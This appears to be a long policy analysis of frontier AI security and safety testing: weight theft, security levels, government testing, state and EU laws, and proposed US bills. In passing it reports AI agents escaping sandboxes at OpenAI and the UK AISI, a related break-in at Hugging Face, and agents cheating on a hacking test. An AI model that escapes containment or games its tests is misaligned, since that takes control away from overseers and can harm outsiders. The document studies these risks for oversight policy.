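The table compares the companies with the two kinds of government testing that matter most here. "Evidence missing" means there is too little public information to judge.

| | Frontier companies | UK AISI | US classified testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | The better-protected ones are at around SL3; no confirmed theft of frontier weights, but several intrusions | Usually holds no weights; how well it protects its access to models: evidence missing | Strong protections in classified facilities; whether all reviews take place there, and whether anyone has stolen a model: evidence missing |
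| **Containment** | Known failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Failed in 10 of 122 runs of one evaluation | Evidence missing |
| **Power to act** | Can stop their own releases, and sometimes have | Cannot demand a model or stop a release | Cannot stop a release under the executive order; the Commerce Department used export law in June |
| **Speed** | Can test throughout training, but release cycles are getting shorter | Depends on when companies share a model; paused its riskiest tests for about two months | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; actual length: evidence missing |
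| **Staff** | Know their own models best and can pay the most | Strong technical team on lower pay | Can use secret knowledge of real attacks; size of the team: evidence missing |
| **Openness** | Publish a lot, but choose what to leave out | Publishes methods, many results and an account of its own failure | The framework and its results are secret |
| **Conflict of interest** | Sell the models they test | Sells no models, but needs the companies' goodwill | The NSA could use the hacking abilities it assesses |

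The evidence does not support ranking UK AISI above the companies at containment. UK AISI made a similar mistake and had also missed warnings. It responded better than OpenAI or Anthropic afterwards, noticing the mistake sooner, stopping for longer and giving a fuller first account.

### Why nobody outside can judge the US process

Officials have not published how many models they have tested, how many runs they carried out or what went wrong. Without that information, the lack of reported accidents means little. UK AISI's count of 19 actions is informative because it also disclosed that they came from 122 runs.

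The British incident affected people outside the institute, who could have raised the alarm if the institute had stayed silent. A model on an isolated network cannot contact a stranger or leave traces on a public website, so isolation would have prevented the harm UK AISI risked in July. But if a model took over machines inside a classified facility, nobody outside would see it, and officials could classify the record.

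Outsiders do not know how isolated the tests are. The "high-security environment" in the US framework could be a network with no outside connection or one that is connected but well guarded. Full isolation would limit what the tests can measure, because real attackers use the internet. Testers could copy tools onto the closed network in advance, but they would have to guess which ones a model might look for.

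Secrecy of this kind can last for decades. American codebreakers found the evidence against Fuchs in intercepted Soviet messages, but the US government did not make that work public until 1995, 45 years after his conviction.

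## What would raise security at the companies?

The better-protected AI companies are probably near SL3, the security level at which a company should be able to stop criminals but not a leading state's intelligence service. More spending would take them part of the way to the higher levels, but there is an economic reason to expect some of them not to spend more.

### Why a company may spend too little

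A company whose model is stolen loses part of its lead over its rivals. If the thief then uses the model to hack hospitals or speed up a weapons programme, other people are harmed. Economists call this harm an externality, and a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that protection costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. Each year it would save, on average, 8% of what a theft would cost.

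| Who is counting | Loss from a theft | Average yearly saving | Saving minus the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Society, including the company | $50 billion | $4 billion | +$3 billion |

The protection would benefit society but leave the company worse off. The company would buy it only if a theft cost the company itself more than $12.5 billion. Outsiders don't know the real figures, so the example shows how a careful company could underspend on security, but not how much any company underspends.

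Strict controls also slow research. If the same protection delayed work worth $3 billion a year, its total cost would be $4 billion and the gain to society would disappear. But the delay costs the company more than it costs society, because some of that $3 billion might only move to rivals whose models customers buy instead of waiting.

Competition further weakens a company's incentive to protect itself, because a spy agency needs only one frontier model and may steal it from a less secure competitor instead. Electricity suppliers and card-payment firms once had a similar problem, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other American industries. Both industries adopted common standards so that one careless company could not endanger the rest.

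Some people think market pressure is enough to raise security, because AI companies want to protect their intellectual property and have the money and engineers to do it. Anthropic's decision in April to move product engineers to security work supports this view, since no law required it. But Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that market pressure tends to come too late. Companies often act after a breach or a scandal, and strong security takes years to build because every hardware part and software supplier has to meet the standard.

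### What companies cannot do alone

Even a company willing to pay for better security would lack three things that governments have. One is secret intelligence about attackers. A spy agency may learn that a foreign state has recruited one of the company's contractors, or is using a software flaw that nobody has published. The agency usually can't pass on everything it knows, because the details could reveal its source. But it can brief employees who hold security clearances, or give the company a stripped-down warning, such as the address of a hostile server.

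Any company could use the September warning about Chinese distillation because it was public (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). But attackers can also learn from a public warning that they have been noticed, which is why agencies keep many of their findings for classified briefings.

Companies also have difficulty vetting employees. The draft standard for SL5 calls for a company to interview its most trusted employees and their references, and to verify what they say. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a government clearance. But a foreign intelligence service can prepare an agent for interviews, and a company cannot check the agent's story against intelligence files. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal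 powers to close this gap.

Companies also struggle to test their defenses against a state's attack. RAND's SL4 describes an attack by 100 specialists working for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Ten testers hired for a month would put in less than 1% of that effort, and they would not have a spy agency's collection of unpublished flaws. A company that passed such a test would learn little about its chances against China or Russia.

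In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked possible improvements and put several of these near the top. Better sharing of threats and incidents came second for importance, and specifications for top-tier attack tests came second for cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance, meaning clear government policies to discourage states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence would lower the chance of an attack rather than the chance that it succeeds, and no company can threaten a foreign state with sanctions.

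The rankings come from only about 20 leaders and specialists. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits and ran the faulty test environments behind several of the 2026 incidents. They disclosed that their firm could profit from the recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. RAND's description of the attackers also supports government-grade testing, so the case for it does not depend on the survey.

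### What RAND recommended and what Washington has done

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. The researchers mainly recommend measures that companies cannot take alone. President Trump ordered some similar measures in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026).

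| RAND's recommendation | Closest US government step by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write technical standards for protecting model weights | NSPM-11 orders baseline security practices, but for the government's own national security work |
| Give AI companies one lead contact in the federal government | In October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate dealings with AI firms and others |
| Set up faster channels for classified intelligence | NSPM-11 lists threat intelligence among the things agencies may share |
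| Use NSA and CISA attack teams to test companies' defences | NSPM-11 allows joint attack exercises |
| Help companies vet their staff | NSPM-11 allows agencies to assist |

For the attack tests, RAND proposed red teams, which imitate an enemy, and purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together so the defenders learn from each attempt. For vetting, it pointed to government programmes that already screen people outside government, such as transport workers.

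NSPM-11 directed the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October. Besides the help listed in the table, the partnerships may cover protecting data centres and joint research that companies could not do alone. Agencies may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

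The memorandum is in force, but it binds agencies, not companies. It lists vetting and an attack test only as things the partnerships "may include", so an agency could comply without offering either. A company that receives no help cannot sue for it. The work also depends on uncertain funding from Congress, as does the clearinghouse for AI threats that Executive Order 14409 created. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

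The main public sign of progress is the NSA's statement on 8 December that it was working with AI companies on defence. The agency said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement confirms that the government sees a current threat and is giving some help, but not which companies get it, whether agencies have vetted anyone, or whether they have tested a company's network by attacking it.

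It is also unclear who is in charge. The task force, which Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force", could become the single contact that RAND wanted. But CISA, the civilian agency that helps private companies defend their networks, has no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). RAND had counted on CISA for some of the attack tests.

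Government help may be less effective than its supporters expect. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Agencies have information the companies lack, but they will have to share it fast enough for the companies to use it.

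### Preparing for SL5 before a company needs it

Intelligence and testing can improve a company's defences within months, but SL5 requires buildings, chips and staff that take years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to start early enough to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

In the invented example, where the yearly chance of theft is 10%, a company that started building SL5 security only when it needed it, and took two years, would have a 19% chance of having its model stolen in the meantime. A company that had prepared and could switch in six months would have a chance of about 5%.

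Companies need to plan building security early because the protections are hard to add later. Thiergart and colleagues want the walls, floor and ceiling to form one unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. They would also ban wireless devices and run any cables that leave the secure area through hardened conduits with alarms. Where staff keep sensitive material in the open, guards would have to respond to an intruder alarm within five minutes.

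AI chips have an even longer lead time, because chip makers need years to add a security feature. AI companies therefore have to ask for one while a chip is still in design. The draft suggests that a company might instead limit its chips to a set of pre-checked operations that cannot leak the weights, alone or in combination. This would need no new hardware, but it would make the software harder to build.

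Training data and code can carry hidden instructions or flaws that sabotage a model later. The draft would require companies to keep everything from outside in a separate holding area until software and, where necessary, people had checked it. The task force acknowledges that current checks cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work, so a company could complete the buildings and still let an attack in with its training data.

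The task force has helped to define the work, but SL5 remains a voluntary proposal, and the March 2026 text is only version 0.1. A company could call itself compliant without an outside inspection. Under the intelligence rules that the draft borrows, a government official approves secure buildings, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve them.

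The timetable may also be too slow. The draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal work than for sale. Delaney and Acharya likewise think a thief trying to reach the frontier would target models still in internal use. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, about two years before the SL5 buildings are due to be ready.

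Delaney and Acharya think SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, though they give no figure. If they are right, there is a case for public money, since the public would receive most of the benefit. Congress could pay for the parts that every company needs, such as research on secure chips, without paying for any one company's data centre.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union already have laws that cover security at AI companies. California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it will impose similar duties.

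The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must say which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it should expect. The company must then adopt suitable measures, such as encrypting the weights and recording everywhere it stores them.

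| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main security duty** | Publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | Much the same | Protect the model adequately; under the code, set a security goal and meet it |
| **Reporting a theft of weights** | Within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury; within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours for critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Within five days under the code |
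| **Who checks** | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
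| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law makes a company's security promises enforceable but does not set a minimum level of security. A company that promises only to keep out criminals can comply while remaining vulnerable to attacks by governments. The law may encourage modest promises, because it holds a company only to the promises it makes. It also lets companies black out details that would help an attacker, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to notice a broken promise.

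California's reporting rule has a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, there might be no deaths or injuries, and without them the company would not have to report the theft to California, though it would under the EU code. This difference matters because the lack of known thefts is such weak evidence about what state attackers have done. A duty to report would help only if the company discovered the theft, but it would remove the company's choice to stay silent.

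Penalties differ even more. In the worked example, the company saves $600 million a year by going without protection, so a $1 million fine would hardly change its decision. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.2 billion. If the company put its chance of paying that at 50% each year, the expected fine would equal the saving. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies could dispute what "adequate" means.

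The code is also optional. Meta refused to sign it, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that signed do not have to apply the code's security measures to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

None of the three laws expressly requires a company to withstand a leading state's intelligence service. The EU's law comes closest, because a company should now expect such attackers and the NSA has said publicly that they are active. If the Commission agreed that companies should expect them, it could demand something near SL4 without a new law.

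### Three ways to make a higher standard binding

Mitch and colleagues designed three regimes that would go beyond today's American rules. All three remain proposals.

Under the strictest proposal, Congress would create a security institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, and the institute would assign each one a risk tier based on the computing power used to train it. Government staff would inspect companies, try to break into their systems and review quarterly risk reports. Companies that failed to fix problems would face rising fines and eventually a suspension of operations.

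A milder version would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government. Officials could introduce it through existing purchasing rules, but companies could avoid it by giving up federal business. The government might also judge its own suppliers leniently. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", so they would have a reason to overlook a weakness in a model they wanted.

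In the third regime, an industry body would set standards, send in outside auditors and publish a list of certified companies. Companies might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But a body that needs its members' consent would struggle to demand protections that slow all of them down, and a company could leave.

Experience in other industries favours legally binding standards over voluntary ones. For years the American electricity industry relied on voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable after the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history. Even then, a review found that the industry's cybersecurity rules did not cover all recommended practices.

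A law also needs people to enforce it. The US health department cut its medical privacy investigators by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to just 60, while complaints and breaches rose. Slow federal approval of cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved ones. A new AI security institute would have to hire the same scarce specialists the AI companies want.

Companies publish little about how well their defences work, so RAND could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security. It instead ranked the options using incentives and case histories. On that evidence, a law is the most promising way to get protection against attacks by states, because a company can leave either of the two voluntary regimes when taking part costs it more than it gains.

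### What stricter security could cost

Lost productivity is the most immediate drawback. Researchers on an isolated network would find it harder to use outside tools, and some might prefer to work elsewhere. To limit this, the SL5 draft applies the tightest rules only to machines that hold the weights. On the rest of the isolated network, AI models could write and run experiments in confined machines without a full human review each time.

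That helps people who develop new methods, but not those who need direct access to the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to test and sign all their code before using it, and could not try out ideas interactively. Many of them do this work to find out whether a model is safe. By making its model harder to steal, a company could therefore also make it harder to understand, unless it gave safety researchers enough staff and priority to get their code approved quickly.

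A common rule would stop companies in the same country from gaining an advantage by skipping protections. It would not bind foreign competitors, and critics worry that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. But a Chinese company that could steal an American model would catch up without doing the research. Whether the rule is worth the delay depends on how much theft it prevents, which is another reason to test defences properly.

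Vetting could shut out foreign researchers, who do much of the work at American AI companies. US security clearances normally require citizenship. American law generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A government clearance requirement could therefore make it legal for companies to exclude people they could not otherwise reject. Excluding noncitizens would also miss the many spies and leakers who are citizens, such as Theodore Hall at Los Alamos.

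Companies could reduce the harm by reserving the strictest vetting for the few people who can copy model weights or enter the most secure rooms. Screening for transport workers, which RAND gives as a model, is open to permanent residents. It is also much less thorough than vetting for a security clearance, so it would probably be more likely to catch someone with a serious criminal record than to catch a trained spy.

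Security rules also go out of date. American officials did not revise their cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants found it no longer relevant. AI changes much faster than chemical plants. A law could instead set a goal, such as stopping a named class of attacker, and let companies choose the methods. Compliance would then be harder to judge, so inspectors would have to test the system by attacking it instead of working through a checklist. The legal authority behind the rules can also lapse. Congress let the chemical programme's authority expire in 2023, and officials can no longer enforce its rules.

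Closer dependence on the state is harder to avoid. NSPM-11 promises security help, but it also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. In a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, a company's access to warnings about foreign spies could depend on such an exception.

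The NSA's interest in cryptography raises a similar concern. Reuters reported in December that the agency was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive AI research on codes, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). The NSA might also see significant code-breaking results first. AI companies had reportedly paused such research under pressure from the agency, which denied that it was slowing technology down. Because the NSA breaks codes, it has its own reasons to want those results early, and a company that relies on it for protection may find it hard to refuse.

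Government partners can also cause leaks. In July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya.

Congress could make companies less dependent on the government's goodwill by guaranteeing security help to every company whose models exceed a set level of capability, even if the company is in a dispute with the government. It could also assign this work to an agency that neither buys the models nor uses them for spying. CISA would fit better than the NSA, although it would need the NSA's intelligence to help much against foreign states.

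## What would make safety testing binding?

A US company can decline government testing, or take part, get a bad result and release the model anyway. Executive Order 14409 made the process voluntary, and a later president could revoke the order. For a test result to limit what a company does, a law would have to provide five things:

- a duty to submit models for testing;
- a tester that the company neither chooses nor pays;
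- a standard, set in advance, for which results are unacceptable;
- an official with the power to stop a model that fails;
- a public account of the results, so that outsiders can see whether anyone acted on them.

The voluntary process provides only the independent tester, because government staff do the testing at public expense. Its classified threshold determines which models they should review, not which are too dangerous to sell. Several proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps.

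### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a compulsory testing programme within 90 days.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. At a million billion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take almost four months to do that many. Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and give the department whatever it needed for it, which could include code, training data and model weights. The department would run classified tests in which attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies would try to get around the safeguards. It would then give the company a formal report on the risks.

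A company that refused to take part could not deploy its model. The fine for refusing, or for deploying anyway, would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, or just under 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The ban on deployment would therefore put more pressure on a large company than the minimum fine.

But a company can avoid the ban by taking part in testing, whatever the results. It could submit a model, learn from the department that the model helps people build weapons, and sell it the next day without breaking this law.

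The sponsors put testing before rules so that the tests can supply evidence for those rules. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements. Congress can hardly set a pass mark for tests that nobody has developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose main requirements relied on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress never acted on the plan, the government could find dangerous models during those years but would have no power under this law to stop them.

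The definition of "deploy" leaves another gap because it covers only releasing a model, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not have covered the internal research model that most of OpenAI's agents ran on in July.

The duty to take part might have covered OpenAI's research model, because it applies to companies that build systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including companies that have only begun training one. OpenAI could have argued that a research model was not meant for commerce. Even if it had lost that argument, the department could have demanded the weights and tested the model, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop using it. The bill also does not require companies to report an escape, although its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to include one.

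### Audits instead of government tests

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have hired a private auditor licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

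On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the same representatives introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its duties increase with a company's size:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
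| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed verifier must also judge whether the company's protections are adequate. About five companies are large enough to need one, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

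The bill's standard for that judgement is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage would be $10 billion. Many people would refuse to accept that risk. Verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and methods, within minimum government rules, so companies could look for the most lenient verifier.

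Unlike the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Under the act, the secretary could have suspended OpenAI's research model in July only by showing that agents trying to cheat on a hacking test might soon cause catastrophic harm.

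The reporting rule might have mattered more. It would require a company to report a loss of control even if nobody was harmed. If the escapes that OpenAI staff saw in late May counted as a loss of control, the government would have heard about them within days, well before the break-in. The bill does not define the term, and the Canary Institute wants the sponsors to make clear that it includes sandbox escapes.

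The institute also objects that officials could not investigate what companies report. That is largely true for smaller developers, but the government could order an extra assessment of the largest ones after an incident and demand the unredacted report and supporting material. The verifier would have access to staff and internal records, and would have to judge the company's governance. OpenAI excluded those subjects from the outside review it arranged in August.

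The bill would also require companies to report unauthorised access to model weights whether or not it led to injury, which California's law does not require. In return, it would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Canary Institute warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties and leave the bar on state rules in place. Companies would then face fewer binding rules than they do now.

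Both bills rely on the 10^26 threshold, which will become less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about an eighth as many in two years, which is below the threshold. The largest companies' newest models would probably stay above it, but a smaller developer could build a model with today's dangerous abilities without being covered. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could change the definition only with Congress's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

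### Blocking a release or shutting a model down

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

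The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of "independent judges". They had not published any text.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a separate six-point framework on 7 October. NIST would set safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent audits would check compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Continuous testing would suit models that a company uses for months before release. Cantwell has not settled what would happen to a company whose model failed, though a committee aide mentioned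 possible civil or criminal penalties.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, deals with emergencies rather than routine tests. Companies would have to be able to shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so or to take a milder step, such as slowing a model or limiting access to it. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

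A company would also have to report certain incidents and keep its records, including the weights, so that investigators could work out what happened. But the bill does not require tests beforehand, so officials might learn of a danger only after a model had caused an incident.

| | Duty to take part | Who tests or checks | Standard | Power to stop a model | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
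| **Voluntary US process** | No | Government | Secret threshold for review, no pass mark | None under the order | None |
| **S. 2938** | Yes | Department of Energy | None yet | Can bar release if a company does not take part | None required |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Yes, in audits | Firms the company hires | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Emergency orders, including for internal use | Redacted reports |
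| **Senate draft** | Under discussion | Disputed | Duty of care | Can block unsafe releases | Not known |
| **Cantwell framework** | Yes | Government and outside groups | Set by NIST | Undecided | Companies disclose risks |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | No duty to test | Nobody before an incident | Rules from CISA on which incidents count | Emergency orders | Not known |

A law could combine government testing, as in S. 2938, with published standards and the power to restrict internal use. None of the proposals yet combines all three.

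### Where the proposals stand after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Progress before the election | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; its sponsors pressed for a vote in September | Will lapse unless it passes by early January |
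| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, never introduced as a whole | The FRONTIER Act carries on its core |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees in July | Will lapse unless it passes by early January |
| Senate draft | Talks had stalled by 29 September | Thune and Cruz lose their majority posts |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only, with no bill text | Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee |
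| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Will lapse unless it passes by early January |

Senate negotiators might not introduce an AI safety bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of these bills, approved by the science committee in June, would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

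House Democrats have begun to plan for the new Congress in January. In November, Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for that Congress, according to Reason magazine. The ban would go further than testing because it would apply even if a company passed a test. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Lieu had earlier proposed a bipartisan House committee on AI if Democrats won.

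The change of control removes one obstacle. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, had signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before the election. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could still veto any that pass. In September he called warnings that AI would take over the world a hoax. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while those close to what companies already did had passed. Judging by that record, Congress is more likely to require audits and published reports than to give officials general power to block releases. But the study only covers evidence up to June, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere changed the politics.

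### Who should do the testing?

The FRONTIER Act would let a company hire and pay its own auditor or verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate risky mortgage investments and they gave many of those investments top grades. The risk may be greater in AI, because a verifier for the largest developers would have only about five possible clients, and losing one would shrink its market by about a fifth.

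To guard against this, the bill would bar an auditor and the company it checks from owning a stake in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first. Verifiers could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. Every year the Government Accountability Office would report on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

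But verifiers would also be almost immune from lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it would also mean that a careless verifier risked little more than losing its licence.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors instead. Universities or non-profit groups run these centres under long-term government contracts. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity.

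Under this proposal, the Department of Defense would choose the centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision about a model. The NSA would no longer apply its own secret standard without an outside check. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The research centres would be more independent of AI companies than a verifier with five clients but less independent of the government. The Department of Defense sponsors some of them and wants to use the models they would assess. The Department of Energy, which would run the tests under S. 2938, has a similar conflict because its laboratories already use OpenAI's models. Congress could reduce both conflicts by charging companies a fee and having an agency that does not use the models choose and pay the assessor.

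The federation's proposal would make reviews better but not binding. Companies could still decline to take part, and nobody would gain the power to block a release.

### Protecting employees who report problems

Even a good tester sees only part of what happens inside a company. Officials can learn more from employees who can safely report problems, like the ones OpenAI staff noticed before July.

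The Great American AI Act would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law. A worker fired for reporting could have got the job back, with double back pay, interest, damages and legal costs. The draft also required the largest companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so breaking a framework would have counted as a violation. An employee who thought the framework itself was too weak would have had less protection.

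The FRONTIER Act dropped the section protecting whistleblowers. The Act would let any member of the public report an incident to the government in confidence, but a company that identified the person could still punish them. The Canary Institute considers the omission odd and thinks the sponsors could restore the protection with a short amendment. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. That protection might survive the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's limits on state law do not mention whistleblowers.

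Legal protection would also make insiders' claims easier to check. An official who knew a witness's name and job could ask for documents and test the account, even if the public never learned who the witness was.

### Would the government have enough expertise?

A compulsory system could fail for lack of qualified staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical blog post, describes CAISI as short of resources and talent, and cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and would give most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, funded only by fees that cover the cost of registering companies. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale.

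UK AISI's success in recruiting suggests that governments can solve this problem. They also don't need expertise in every subject. Cantwell's aide suggested that national security specialists should test whether models help people build biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. That division makes sense because classified knowledge helps testers recognise dangerous weapons instructions but does little to help them detect deception.

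Officials' lack of expertise is a stronger argument against giving them a veto immediately than against making companies submit models for testing. An inexperienced tester who can only demand access may waste some of the company's time, but one with a veto could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Congress could therefore require companies to submit models first and add a veto once the tests had proved reliable, provided it set a date for that decision.

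### Delay and political misuse

Johnson argued in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". How much testing slows companies down depends largely on whether the wait has a limit. A fixed 30-day review would delay each release by at most a month without making releases less frequent. It would affect American rivals equally, but foreign competitors would gain up to a month. An open-ended review would burden companies more because they could not plan around it.

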